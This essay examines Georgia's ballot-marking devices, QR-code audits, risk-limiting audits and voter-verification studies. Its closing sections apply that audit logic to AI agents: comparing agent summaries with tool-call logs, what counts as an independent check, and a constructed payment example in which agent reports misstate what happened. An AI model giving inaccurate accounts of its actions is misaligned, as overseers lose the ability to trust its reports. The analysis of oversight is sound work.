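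According to Wilson and colleagues, no manual decoding has ever found a QR code that disagreed with its text, in nearly 10 million BMD ballot images over four elections. Enhanced Voting decodes a code by hand only when it cannot otherwise explain a discrepancy, so it has decoded very few. The full set of images is still some evidence that the codes match the text, because the cast vote record comes from the code. A false code would normally produce a record that disagreed with the text, and the software would flag the ballot.

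### What an image audit depends on

Enhanced Voting wrote its software separately from the voting system, but the images and the cast vote records both come from the scanners under test. A compromised scanner could count a false vote and save an altered image to match, and the audit would then find perfect agreement. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that current voting systems do not cryptographically sign their files, so auditors cannot fully verify that the files are complete and unaltered. They have no reason to think anyone tampered with Georgia's data, but they cite a 2019 paper that one of them, Matt Bernhard, co-wrote on automatically manipulating ballot images.

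Files can also change without any attack. In Murray County, workers rescanned a ballot during the June runoff, and the new scan overwrote the image of a different ballot. The county had exported its cast vote records the day before, so the records showed 19 votes for Josh McLaurin while the images showed 18. Enhanced Voting noticed the error because the two files disagreed. If the county had exported both files after the rescan, they would probably have matched, with one ballot missing from both and another appearing twice in each.

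For these reasons, Wilson and colleagues consider audits of the paper ballots essential for software independence, which means that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. They recommend using both methods because hand-counting every contest on two million ballots would be slow and introduce new mistakes.

### Which record is official

Under Georgia General Assembly's *SB 189* (2024), the printed text on a ballot is the official vote for counting, recounts and audits, even if the code disagrees with it. The law prohibits scanners from counting QR codes or barcodes, but lets them count the words or a mark that clearly shows the voter's choice. Supporters argued that voters could not tell whether the codes matched their choices. AJC reported that there was no indication at the time that scanners had miscounted any codes.

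The ban was due to start on July 1, 2026, but the state had not replaced its machines. Representative Victor Anderson warned that without a new law, counties might have to count every midterm vote by hand, according to ABC News. On June 25, Governor Brian Kemp signed a law postponing the ban, according to Ballotpedia's *Georgia enacts legislation extending voting machine deadline, establishing automatic hand recounts* (2026).

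The new law, Georgia General Assembly's *SB 3EX* (2026), delays the ban until January 1, 2028. It also delays the rule that the text is the official vote, because both are in the same section of the 2024 law. Until then, the older wording applies, which makes the printed paper ballot official in recounts and audits but does not specify the text. By January 31, 2027, a committee must recommend specifications for a new system based on hand-marked ballots.

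SB 3EX also introduces a hand recount for eight statewide offices, including governor and attorney general, but not for US Senate races. It applies when the contest is first or second on the ballot and the margin is no more than half a percentage point. The hand count then becomes the official result, as Billard and Emerson (2026) explain. Other close races get Georgia's ordinary recount, in which workers scan the ballots again, according to CEIMN's *Georgia Recount Laws*. For BMD ballots, the scanners read the same codes a second time.

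It is less clear whether an RLA can change a result in Georgia. House Bill 974 defines an incorrect outcome as one that differs from a manual recount of the paper, and limits the chance that such an outcome is "not detected or corrected". This wording could allow an audit to find the wrong winner without correcting the result. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* notes that the statute does not specify whether audit results are binding. The 2020 hand count agreed with the machines about the winner, and its totals did not replace the original ones, so there is no precedent for what happens when an audit finds a different winner. In Colorado, by contrast, a full hand count replaces the reported result.

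### Whether votes should be in barcodes at all

VotingWorks, which also conducts Georgia's RLAs, considers the worry about barcodes a distraction. It accepts that a barcode could disagree with the text and that most voters would not notice, but argues that the mismatch would stay on the paper, where an audit would find it if it affected enough ballots. Hand-marked ballots can have similar errors, since a printer can put the candidates in the wrong order or print the ovals slightly out of place. VotingWorks argues for running an RLA in either case.

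The faults in Georgia support part of this. A scanner could attach the wrong record to any kind of ballot, and a scanner with an outdated list could misread a filled-in oval just as it misread position 4. Antrim County had a similar problem in 2020 with hand-marked ballots. But a scanner that read the word "Yes" would probably have counted the Candler votes correctly, as Enhanced Voting's software did.

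Verified Voting, like Appel, objects only to codes that hold votes. Its most telling example is an error discovered during a 2023 election. It says that in such cases poll workers may give varying instructions, and may tell some voters to ignore the text and trust the code. VotingWorks treats the text as clearly the voter's intent, but whether the text is the legal vote depends on the state. Verified Voting also says that vote codes are unnecessary when BMDs fill in ovals.

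Appel objects that voters cannot check the mark the scanner will use. An RLA can partly make up for this, but only in the contests that officials audit, which until 2026 normally meant one or two per election in Georgia. The image audit covers the rest. This makes it a better answer to the barcode problem than VotingWorks had when it made its case in 2020, although it is less secure than counting paper.

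### Stark's case against the paper trail

Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, argues that Georgia's audits start from paper that nobody has good reason to trust. He argues that BMDs can print the wrong votes. His other objections concern record-keeping and would apply even if every voter marked their ballot by hand.

His evidence comes from the 2020 presidential election. Georgia had planned to audit a sample of ballots, but the original margin between Joe Biden and Donald Trump was 0.3%, according to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). The Carter Center explains that with a margin this small, finding the sampled ballots would have been more work than counting everything. Workers in all 159 counties hand-counted just over 5 million ballots in 41,881 batches.

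In Fulton County, Stark compared the handwritten tally sheets with the published results. He found 1,927 sheets but only 1,916 rows of data, and identified 11 sheets whose votes were missing from the totals. Those sheets contained more than 3,900 votes, in a state that Biden won by fewer than 12,000. Including them would have increased Biden's lead by 706, so they do not suggest that the wrong candidate won, but their omission means the published audit was not a complete count of the votes that workers had tallied.

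Some differences remain unexplained. In one Fulton precinct, Trump had 193 election-day votes in the original count, 162 in the machine recount, and 243 in the hand count. Stark lists a mismatch between codes and text among the possible causes, along with faulty software or settings, but he has no evidence of such a mismatch. He objects that nobody investigated, and that the audit compared totals without checking the code against the text on any individual ballot.

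State officials attributed the differences to human error. The Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 general election risk limiting audit* cites a 2012 study that found error rates of up to 2% in hand counts. Stark answers that the study was a laboratory experiment with 108 people and 120 ballots, none of which resembled Georgia's BMD ballots. Even a 2% error rate would not explain a gap of 50 votes in a precinct that size. He sees no sign of widespread fraud, but he thinks the records are too poor to establish who won. That seems a strict standard, since two machine counts and a hand count all found the same winner. But all three counts used the same paper, so none could show that the paper was complete.

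Stark wants Georgia's counties to adopt independent manifests and proper ballot accounting. Georgia published its ballot manifests after the May 2026 audit, but publishing them does not by itself show where the numbers came from. The image audit does not independently check the number of ballots either. If a worker scans a ballot twice, the scanner produces two images and two cast vote records, and each image matches its record.

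Stark confirmed that Fulton County scanned 214 BMD ballots twice in its 2020 machine recount. He could tell because two batches began with the same 214 sets of votes in the same order, including write-ins for Willie Nelson and Alexander Hamilton. Without such clues, it is hard to tell from low-resolution scans of BMD ballots whether one ballot was scanned twice or two voters made the same choices.

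## Why agreement between text and code does not show what the voter chose

In the same county with 100,000 BMD ballots, voters again prefer Betsy Brown to Alan Ames by 52,000 to 48,000. This time, on 7,000 ballots from Brown's voters, the faulty BMDs print Ames in the text as well as in the code. The scanners count 55,000 votes for Ames and 45,000 for Brown. Auditors draw 61 ballots, every text matches its cast vote record, and the audit ends. A hand count of all 100,000 ballots would also find 55,000 votes for Ames. An image audit like Georgia's would find nothing wrong either, because it also takes the printed text as the voter's choice.

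The theory of these audits assumes that the paper ballot correctly records the voter's choice. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* bases this on the assumption that every voter had the chance to examine the ballot and correct any errors before casting it, but does not assume that voters did so.

### Three ways a BMD can print a bad ballot

*No Simple Answers* (Adler, 2022), a primer from the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, describes three attacks on what a BMD prints. A bug or a wrong setting could have the same effects. In an inconsistent barcode attack, the BMD prints the voter's choices correctly in the text but puts different ones in the barcode.

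A text swap attack also works without a barcode, on BMDs that print a full ballot with filled ovals, because the scanner reads only the position of the filled oval and not the name next to it. The BMD swaps the two printed names and fills the oval next to "Brown", which is now in the position the scanner counts as a vote for Ames.

In a switched intent attack, the BMD prints the wrong selections in the text itself. The table shows what happens to a voter who chose Brown.

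| Attack | Text | Scanner counts | Can the voter notice? | Can a hand count of the text correct the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent barcode | Brown | Ames | Practically never | Yes |
| Text swap | Brown | Ames | Only by comparing the layout with a sample ballot | Yes |
| Switched intent | Ames | Ames | Yes, by reading the text | No |

Adler found no evidence that any such attack has affected a real election, although researchers have shown for years that they are feasible.

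The names "inconsistent barcode" and "switched intent" come from computer scientist Dan Wallach's *On the security of ballot marking devices*. He expects attackers to avoid the inconsistent barcode attack, because even one ballot whose code disagrees with its text is lasting proof that something went wrong. A switched intent attack leaves no such ballot. If he is right, auditing text against code gives a capable attacker a reason to choose the one attack in the table that the audit cannot detect.

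### The argument against relying on BMD paper

Appel and colleagues argue that no audit can make up for this. Their case has six premises:

1. A BMD is a computer, so hacking, a bug or a wrong setting can make it print votes that the voter did not choose.
2. Only the voter can notice, because nobody else sees, or should see, what the voter touched on the screen.
3. Few voters will notice and report a wrong printout.
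4. A voter who does notice cannot prove it to anyone.
5. Officials therefore cannot tell a true report from a mistake or a lie, and have no sensible rule for acting on reports.
6. Even if officials become convinced that the BMDs altered votes, they cannot work out from the paper who really won.

They conclude that voters who are able to mark a ballot with a pen should not use BMDs.

A voter usually can't prove the error by showing a poll worker the screen. On a typical BMD, the choices have disappeared from the screen by the time the ballot comes out, and hacked software could change the screen to match the paper anyway. In most places, voters also can't legally film themselves voting, because it would break ballot secrecy.

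The fifth premise depends on how officials could respond to voters' complaints. If they voided an election whenever 1 voter in 400 complained, a few dishonest voters could overturn any result they disliked. If they investigated instead, examining the machines might reveal a hack but could never rule one out.

If the BMDs alter one contest on 5% of ballots, 10% of voters check that contest carefully, and half of those who check notice the error, then 5% × 10% × 50% = 0.25% of voters, or 1 in 400, ask for a new ballot. The manufacturer Election Systems & Software recommended 27,000 machines for Georgia's 7 million voters, or about 260 voters per machine, so the average machine would produce less than one complaint. The other 4.75% of ballots stay wrong. Each one moves the margin by two votes, so the margin still shifts by 9.5 points. Appel and colleagues give 9.75 because they count each corrected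 ballot as restoring one vote to the margin instead of two.

The calculation assumes that voters of all parties are equally likely to check. It also depends heavily on the 10% and 50% figures, which Appel and colleagues chose as illustrations.

### Who has to be able to detect the error

Software independence rules out undetectable changes in the outcome. Appel and colleagues object that its definition does not specify who has to detect a change or what evidence that person needs, and they add two stricter properties.

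A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault makes the reported outcome wrong, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. Hand-marked paper ballots have this property if officials keep them secure and audit them. If a hacked scanner reports the wrong winner, people can count the ballots in front of witnesses and find a different winner.

A system is defensible if officials can always produce convincing public evidence for a correct reported outcome, despite any faults that may have occurred. Suppose a losing candidate falsely claims that hackers changed the votes. Officials can answer by recounting hand-marked ballots in public. But a recount of BMD ballots shows only what the machines printed, so officials could not refute the claim even if every machine had worked perfectly.

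STAR-Vote, a research design, is software independent but not contestable. The machine prints and encrypts the voter's choices, and a voter can challenge it to prove that the encrypted vote matches the printed one. A mismatch would be public evidence of a fault. But if the machine prints the wrong name and encrypts that same name correctly, it passes the challenge and, as with a barcode that matches the wrong printed name, only the voter knows that anything is wrong.

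Whether ordinary BMDs are software independent depends on what counts as detection. Adler thinks they can be part of a software-independent system because they produce paper that a voter can verify. Appel and colleagues accept this only if one person's unsupported complaint counts as detecting a fault. The disagreement is mostly about the definition of detection, since neither side thinks the voter can prove the complaint.

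Some designs try to give the voter a witness. In *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026), a voter who sees the wrong candidate marked can cancel the session and vote again, with a polling official watching if the voter agrees. The official would see the error first-hand if the machine repeated it, but if the second ballot printed correctly, the voter would have no more proof than before.

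### How many voters check

The best-known experiment took place in 2019 at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place with real touchscreen voting machines that they had turned into BMDs. They told 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new machine. Each person voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 ballot, and the software changed one contest on every printout.

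Of the 91 people who received no prompt to check, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds and six (6.6%) told a poll worker about the error. Because the group was small, the true reporting rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 14%. The other 150 people received one of six prompts.

| Prompt | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
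| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| Reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| At the scanner: the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| At the scanner: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates, plus the "official record" reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| List of candidates, plus the question about reviewing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Eleven of the 30 people in the group with the sign never noticed it. Reminders seemed to work better after the ballot had printed than before voting began, but the groups were small, and only the last group's reporting rate was significantly higher. When asked about reviewing the printout, one participant replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

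The 86% is encouraging but probably too high for a real election. Participants in that group had to vote from a random list, so they may have checked the printout to confirm they had followed instructions. Voters who brought their own list might check less carefully, and many would not bring one. Bernhard and colleagues still recommend lists, along with spoken reminders between the printer and the scanner.

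Later writers have relied heavily on the result without prompts. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) rounds it to 7% and argues that risk-limiting audits of ballots from ballot-marking devices cannot be effective because the printed ballots are not a trustworthy record of what voters chose.

Field studies measure whether voters look at the printout at all. Appel and colleagues cite observations at a Tennessee polling place in 2018, where half the voters did not look at it, even though they were holding it and had been told to check it. The rest spent an average of four seconds on 18 or more choices. Wallach objects that this was not a controlled study and cannot show how many voters would notice an altered vote. He is right, but the observations do set an upper limit on that number, because voters who never look at the printout cannot notice a change in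 it.

A study for Georgia's secretary of state found a similar figure, with 49% of Election Day voters looking at their printed ballots for at least one second, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Yet CEIR's *Confidence in Georgia 2020 21 Elections* reports that 90% of Georgia's BMD voters said in a survey after the 2020 general election that they had double-checked the printout. The two groups of voters may have differed somewhat, but the gap is large enough to make self-reports a poor guide to how many voters check their ballots.

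### Being able to check and choosing to

A low rate of reported errors could mean that people read their ballots and miss the mistakes, or that they never read them. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, separated these possibilities in a mock election with 108 people in Houston. Only 25 examined the printout, but 19 of them found at least one altered vote. With instructions, 44% of people examined it, compared with 2% without. People were also less likely to examine a ballot with 40 contests than one with five.

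People who choose to examine a ballot may also be better at spotting errors. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, removed that choice by telling all 64 participants to look for differences between the printout and how they had voted. Participants kept their lists of candidates while they checked. They made four errors across 1,440 contests, an accuracy of 99.8%. But most of those contests were unaltered. If the researchers divided people evenly among the test conditions, 224 contests were altered and participants missed three, or about 1.3% of the changes.

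Participants took an average of 57 seconds to carefully check a ballot with five contests and almost four minutes to check one with 40. Few of the voters in Tennessee can have checked their ballots this carefully in four seconds.

Appel says in *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* that voters cannot verify machine-marked ballots effectively and do not try to. The Houston experiments are strong evidence that people can, at least when they have a list, enough time and a reason to expect errors. But the experiments support his second claim, because hardly anyone looked without instructions. Kortum and his co-authors suspect that real voters check more often than people in a mock election because they care about the result. The observations in Tennessee and Georgia are consistent with that, though glancing at a ballot is much less than checking it.

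Many voters also misunderstand what the printout is for. *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots* (Chapman, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024) found that voters had no strong habit of verifying it. The Center for Civic Design reports that fewer than half of the study's 35 participants realised that the paper was the vote officials would count. Some thought the machine or "the cloud" already had their vote, and most trusted the printer as they would a printer at home. Instructions on the BMDs often told them to review the screen before printing, which made the screen seem like the last step. *Check it to Protect it*, a 2025 study of 60 students in mock elections, also focuses on what leads voters to check.

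### Testing the machines while people vote

If voters seldom check their ballots, officials could test the machines instead. Most already run test votes before an election, but malicious software can use the clock to print correct ballots until the polls open. Wallach therefore proposes live testing, also called parallel testing. At random times during voting, auditors mark ballots on the BMDs in polling places, compare the printouts with a script, and keep them out of the ballot box. Because the auditor's intended choices are on record, a single wrong printout can prove a fault, which a voter's complaint cannot.

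Suppose BMDs alter a random share *p* of ballots. The chance that *n* tests catch at least one bad printout is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the machines alter 1% of ballots, 240 tests have a 91% chance of catching at least one altered ballot, 299 tests have a 95% chance, and 459 have a 99% chance. As with an RLA, the number of tests needed hardly depends on how many people vote. Voters in Harris County, Texas, cast about 1.2 million ballots in 2018. Wallach estimates that 104 trained auditors there, two at each early-voting centre, could run about 500 tests over the whole election.

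He also proposes that officials track spoiled ballots, which voters hand back in exchange for new ones. Suppose voters normally spoil 1% of ballots. In an election with 200,000 ballots, officials would expect about 2,000 spoiled ones, and an extra 74 would be unusual enough to investigate. If one in ten voters with an altered ballot notices and hands it back, an attacker could alter about 740 ballots before triggering an investigation, which would move the margin by 0.74 percentage points. The attacker could move the margin by only 0.3 points in a contest with 1.2 million ballots, but by about 3.6 points in one with 9,000. A small share of alert voters can therefore protect a large election fairly well, if officials know the normal rate of spoiled ballots.

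### How many tests would be enough

Stark and Xie reply in *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019, later revised with turnout figures from 2020). They first object to the assumption that ballots are altered at random. An attacker who wants Alice to beat Bob has no reason to alter votes for Alice. The attacker could also target voters who use the audio interface, take a long time, or choose a language other than English. Auditors may rarely imitate these voters, and poll workers may be less likely to believe their complaints. Blind voters are especially vulnerable because no federally certified BMD gives them a way to check the printout.

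Their second objection is that auditors would have to check a large share of the ballots in a small election. The median turnout in US election jurisdictions in 2020 was 4,470 voters. In a contest of that size, altering 23 ballots moves the margin by just over one percentage point. Even if auditors could compare real voters' printouts with what those voters touched on the screen, they would need to check about 545 printouts, or 12% of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 23.

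Wallach had already answered an earlier version of this calculation, which used 2,800 ballots, 14 of them altered. He accepts the arithmetic but calls the example cherry-picked, because the number of tests needed stays roughly fixed as the electorate grows. To detect the same 0.5% rate of alteration among 1.2 million ballots, auditors in Harris County would need about 600 tests. He also argues that small counties have less reason to buy BMDs. That may be true in general, but Georgia uses them in every county, and large counties hold small contests too. Wallach gives the example of Baytown, a city in Harris County with about 9,000 voters. If an attacker altered 400 ballots there, 300 tests spread across the county would have about a 10% chance of catching an alteration.

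The hardest problem is making tests resemble real voting. Wallach would build a statistical model from past ballots, machine logs and usability experiments, then use it to generate test scripts. He considers this a tractable engineering problem. Stark and Xie calculate that auditors would have to watch at least 1.08 million voters in detail to build a model accurate enough to guarantee a 95% chance of detecting changes to 5% of ballots, even if they could run unlimited tests. That exceeds the turnout in 99.7% of US jurisdictions, and watching voters so closely would be illegal.

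This bound is a worst case over all attackers, including ones who know exactly where the auditors' model is wrong. It shows that live testing cannot guarantee detection, but it does not show that testing would miss most attacks. A bug that affects voters at random would probably show up within a few hundred tests, and that alone seems a good reason to run them. But *They may look and look, yet not see* reports no jurisdiction that has tested BMDs this way.

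Counting spoiled ballots has similar limits. Suppose 7% of affected voters notice an error and ask for a new ballot, and voters normally spoil 1% of ballots. Stark and Xie calculate that to keep both false alarms and missed attacks to 5%, officials would need 37,245 voters in a contest with a 5% margin, and 893,176 in one with a 1% margin. If 25% of affected voters noticed, the number needed for the 1% margin would fall to 71,911. These figures are optimistic because they assume officials know the normal rate exactly, but it varies by ballot and election. Someone who wanted to discredit a result could also encourage people to spoil their ballots, which is legal.

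### After a test finds a fault

Even a successful test does not show who won. Both sides accept that if BMDs have altered enough votes to put the outcome in doubt, the only remedy is a new election. Wallach compares this to the emergency procedures for a hurricane or a flood that destroys ballot boxes, and thinks the prospect of a rerun would deter attackers. Appel and colleagues consider reruns impractical, and point out that a full hand count would solve the problem if voters had marked their ballots with pens.

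They accept that enough well-disguised tests might make BMDs contestable, but argue that the tests would not make them defensible. To convince the public that the tests would have caught any serious fault, officials would have to explain how they chose the test times and test votes, and attackers could use that information to avoid detection next time.

Wallach and his critics agree that comparing text with code cannot reveal a switched vote. They disagree about whether other checks can make up for that, which depends a good deal on how many people use the machines. The experiments do not show how often real voters would catch an error in a close race, and no one has tried live testing.

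Bernhard and colleagues consider a race in which the reported margin is 0.5% and officials act only when 1% of BMD voters complain. If everyone votes on a BMD, more than 80% of affected voters would have to notice and report the error for officials to act. In Maryland, where 1.8% of voters used BMDs, 6.7% would be enough, because an attacker would have to alter a far larger share of BMD ballots to change the winner. If BMD voters make up less than half the margin, altering their ballots cannot change the winner.

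Disability rights groups have objected to limiting BMDs to the voters who need them. Adler explains that they fear poll workers would neglect machines that few people use, and that different-looking ballots could reveal how disabled people voted. Verified Voting suggests inviting every 20th voter to use a BMD. With 5% of voters on BMDs, the required error-reporting rate in Bernhard and colleagues' model is 17%, not far above the 14% of people in Ann Arbor who reported an error after a spoken reminder at the scanner.

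## Where an agent's summary fits in the ballot comparison

An auditor could copy the ballot method by drawing a random sample of an agent's tool-call records, comparing each one with its summary, and counting the mismatches. The sampling arithmetic would be the same as for ballots. But a hand count of printed text also relies on a few facts about elections that people at an audit rarely need to state, and it isn't obvious that they hold for agents.

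### The argument behind the hand count

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The voter, who is outside the computer, can check the printed text before casting the ballot.
2. Officials keep every ballot and do not alter the text.
3. Auditors read the text without using the software under test.
4. The codes produce the reported result.

If these hold, and text and code agree on enough random ballots, auditors have strong evidence that the voters' ballots elected the reported winner. That evidence depends mainly on voters having had a chance to check the text, because otherwise auditors would learn only that the BMD had printed the same votes in both forms.

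Agents give users little chance to check their actions. Nobody outside the software sees the hotel cancellation happen, and the agent's report or a digest normally arrives after the booking is gone. A template gives the traveller a better chance, because a harness can fill it in from a pending call and show the line before the call runs, though not every harness does this.

Even a traveller who reads the line in time can't check it as fully as a voter can check a ballot. A voter who chose Brown and reads "Alan Ames" knows the ballot is wrong because they remember their choice. The traveller knows what they wanted, but can't tell from memory whether the hotel's computer really cancelled H-2093 without a refund.

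Keeping the text complete is also harder. Election officials can compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in, but nobody has a list of what an agent's report should mention. The report may cover 200 calls in three sentences, and Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that such a summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred. The report's one advantage is that the user may hold a copy, for instance in an email, that the operator cannot quietly edit. For a digest, an auditor needs the original because running the model again may produce different words. A template produces one line for each record, so its text is complete relative to the log, and anyone can regenerate it. However, it has no line for a call that the harness never logged.

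People can read all three kinds of summary directly, so in a literal sense they don't need the software under test to do so. But the model under test wrote the agent's report, and a digest depends on the harness's log, which is full of text from the same model. Templates are the easiest to make safe because an auditor can write a new one in an afternoon and apply it to the raw log, though it would still print whatever the harness had recorded.

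The premise that the codes produce the result fails for most agent logs, whichever summary you use. A ballot scanner reads 091511 and adds a vote, so the code determines the total. A tool-call record is a by-product of the action. The hotel cancelled the booking because it received a request, and would have done so even if the harness had logged nothing. Counting the text instead of false codes can therefore change the winner of an election, but correcting a false log entry doesn't undo the cancellation.

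There are exceptions. When a company counts log entries and announces that its agents issued 12,000 refunds last month, the number comes from the log, and an audit could test it much as an RLA tests a vote total. Some designs also create the record before the action. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway, a separate computer between the agent and outside services. It stores each call, asks the user to approve it, and then executes only the stored version, so the record determines the action as the code on a ballot determines the vote.

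### Which record corrects the other

When the text and barcode on a ballot disagree, auditors go by the text, because the voter had a chance to reject it. Nobody has vouched for an agent's summary in this way. The harness also writes the tool-call record around the time of the call, while the summary usually comes later. So if the summary and the record disagree, the sensible first guess is that the summary is wrong.

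This reverses what the audit tests. Sixty-one matching ballots are evidence about the codes, while the same number of matching summaries is evidence that their author described the log faithfully. That is useful to know, since most people will read only the summary, but it doesn't test the log itself. Similarly, comparing a company's press release with its accounts can reveal errors in the press release, but a match doesn't show that the accounts are honest.

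An agent's report can disagree with the log even when nobody has misbehaved. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build applications on its Claude models, explains that an application may change a tool's input after the user approves it. Claude receives the result but isn't told about the change. In the guide's example, the application rewrites a command to work in the folder `/tmp/sandbox` instead of `/tmp`, as a sensible precaution. Claude's report would then probably name the wrong folder. If the harness logged the command after the change, the report would be wrong and would disagree with the log. If the harness logged it before the change, the report and the log would agree, but neither would match what ran.

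### Three meanings of "independent"

An "independent" check on an agent could mean any of these:

- **Another reader of the same record.** A second person or program goes over a file or a sheet of paper that already exists. This can catch a misreading.
- **Another record of the same event.** Someone compares two documents that both date from the event. This can catch an error in one of them, unless the same fault put it in both.
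- **Another witness.** Someone who was present gives an account that did not pass through the system under test. This can catch an error that both records share.

In a hand count of BMD ballots, people read the printed words instead of a scanner reading the barcode, but the same machine printed both. Only the voter could tell whether the words matched their choices, and voters aren't there for the count, so it depends on whatever checking they did when they voted.

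Georgia's image audit also uses a new reader, Enhanced Voting's software. The audit covers far more ballots than the hand count, but it has a weaker case for using a separate record because the scanners produce both the images and the cast vote records.

A digest or a template draws only on the agent's log, so it can't count as another record. The agent's own report can, even though it seems the least trustworthy of the three, because the model writes it from its context and not from the log. If the harness gave the model the right result but garbled the entry when writing it to disk, the agent's report could expose the error and a template could not. The report and the log still share a source, so a wrong result that the harness passes to the model can also end up in the log.

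Kodathala and colleagues argue that the independence of a security check depends on where it is located and who can operate it. A password and a one-time code are different kinds of evidence, but if you type both into the same fake website, they protect you from its owner no better than one would. Similarly, if an operator had three models from three companies read one log, their agreement would be good evidence of what the log contains but would add no evidence about whether the payment or the cancellation happened.

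Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that each record should come from a witness in the full sense, a party that was present at the event but is separate from the agent, as a notary or court reporter is separate from the people whose words they take down. For the hotel booking, that party would be the hotel, which could sign a receipt for the call it received.

Public descriptions of agent systems seldom make clear whether anything like this exists. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. They found that 37 clearly described how systems trace actions, but only four made clear whether the work was checked independently of the agent. They looked only at what the documents disclosed, so some systems may have controls that the documents don't describe. Still, four is a rather low number, because they deliberately chose sources with plenty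 of technical detail.

### A payment of 4000

Here is a constructed example. A user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice for $40. The payment tool takes amounts in cents, so the correct request is for 4000. The log entry, with some fields left out, looks like this:

```json
{
  "function": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {"payee": "P-118", "amount": 4000},
  "result": "{\"status\": \"paid\"}"
}
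```

If all goes well, the plumber receives $40 and the agent reports, "I've paid the $40 invoice." This can go wrong in at least four ways.

*The summary gives $4,000.* The model that wrote the summary read 4000 as dollars, but the tool works in cents. The log is right, and the plumber received $40. Comparing the summary with the log can reveal the error only if the person or program doing it knows the tool's unit. A check that only matches digits would accept $4,000 and might flag a correct summary of $40. The tool's definition is needed to interpret the amount, just as the database is needed to turn 091511 into Betsy Brown. A template can produce the same error if its author put a dollar sign in front of the amount. Every payment line would then be wrong by a factor of 100, so the fault would be easy to find with one careful check.

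*The log differs from the request.* Suppose a conversion step runs after the harness has written the log entry, and multiplies the amount by 100 because its programmer thought the model worked in dollars. The harness then sends a request for 400000 cents, and the plumber receives $4,000. The log still shows 4000 cents. The template and the digest are based on the log, and the agent's report is based on the model's own request, so all of them agree on $40. If the payment service repeated the amount in its answer, the log entry would show two different amounts and a careful reader could notice, but this service returns only "paid".

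The opposite fault can also occur, where the request is correct but the logging code drops a zero and records 400. A template or a digest would show that as $4. The agent's report gives $40, which exposes the mismatch, but an auditor who assumes the log is right will wrongly conclude that the report is in error.

*Log and summary agree, and both are wrong.* The payment service returns "paid" when it has only queued the payment, and an hour later the bank rejects it. The harness and the agent both reported the response accurately, but the plumber has not been paid. This case most closely matches the ballot-marking device (BMD) that prints Ames in both the text and the code for a voter who chose Brown.

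*A second payment appears in neither the log nor the summary.* The payment service is slow to answer, so the networking code underneath the harness times out and resends the request. Both requests succeed, and the plumber receives $80. The harness logs only one call, and the model receives only one result. No matter how many log entries an auditor samples, none will show the second payment. Election officials face the same problem with a forgotten box of ballots, so they compile the manifest without relying on the scanner.

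| What went wrong | Log | Agent's report | Plumber receives | Does comparing them reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary mistakes cents for dollars | 4000 | $4,000 | $40 | Yes, if the checker knows the unit |
| Amount changes after logging | 4000 | $40 | $4,000 | No |
| Log loses a digit | 400 | $40 | $40 | Yes, but the report may get the blame |
| Service wrongly answers "paid" | 4000, paid | $40, paid | Nothing | No |
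| Second payment goes unlogged | One payment of 4000 | One payment of $40 | $80 | No |

In every row, the plumber's bank statement would show what happened.

### Why not read the log itself?

A log is ordinary text, so an auditor could ignore the summaries and read the entries. Doing this for a sample of entries is a good idea, and it avoids any error a summary would add. The main reason for comparing agents with barcode ballots is that people can't read barcodes, which doesn't seem to apply to logs.

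But people can read some barcodes. Los Angeles County's *VSAP Ballot and QR Codes* shows the contents of a sample code from the county's BMDs. The code holds 19 short selection IDs, such as 4N, 4E and H, in the same order as the printed choices, along with the device's number and a digital signature. Voters can scan the code with an ordinary phone app and look up the IDs in the county's online key. The county still treats the paper ballot as the official record.

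A published key to the barcode helps a voter who is still holding the ballot, because that voter knows what the code should contain. An auditor using the key weeks later would only repeat the scanner's reading. The printed text is valuable in an audit because the voter could have read it and objected. Making an agent's log readable lets auditors read it, but doesn't mean that anyone could have objected to what it says.

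The main obstacle to reading logs is their volume. A ballot's printed text translates the barcode at about the same length, while an agent's summary shortens the log. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent may take thousands of actions on one task and produce millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Researchers therefore often have another model read the logs, and careful readers of the same material disagree.

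Kirgis and colleagues manually checked 50 tasks in a customer-service benchmark, a standard set of tests for agents, and found 25 faulty. OpenAI's GPT-5, working from transcripts and detailed instructions, flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25. A separate manual check by Amazon researchers agreed with the first on 41 of the 50 tasks. Two people reading "Betsy Brown" on a ballot will hardly ever disagree, so election auditors can treat the readers in a hand count as nearly perfect. Auditors of agent logs would also have to measure their readers' errors.

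### Is a user who approves an action like a voter?

Many agents ask the user for permission before taking a risky action. The user reads a description of the action and can refuse it, which seems similar to a voter checking a printout before the ballot is cast. The user is probably the best candidate for the missing witness.

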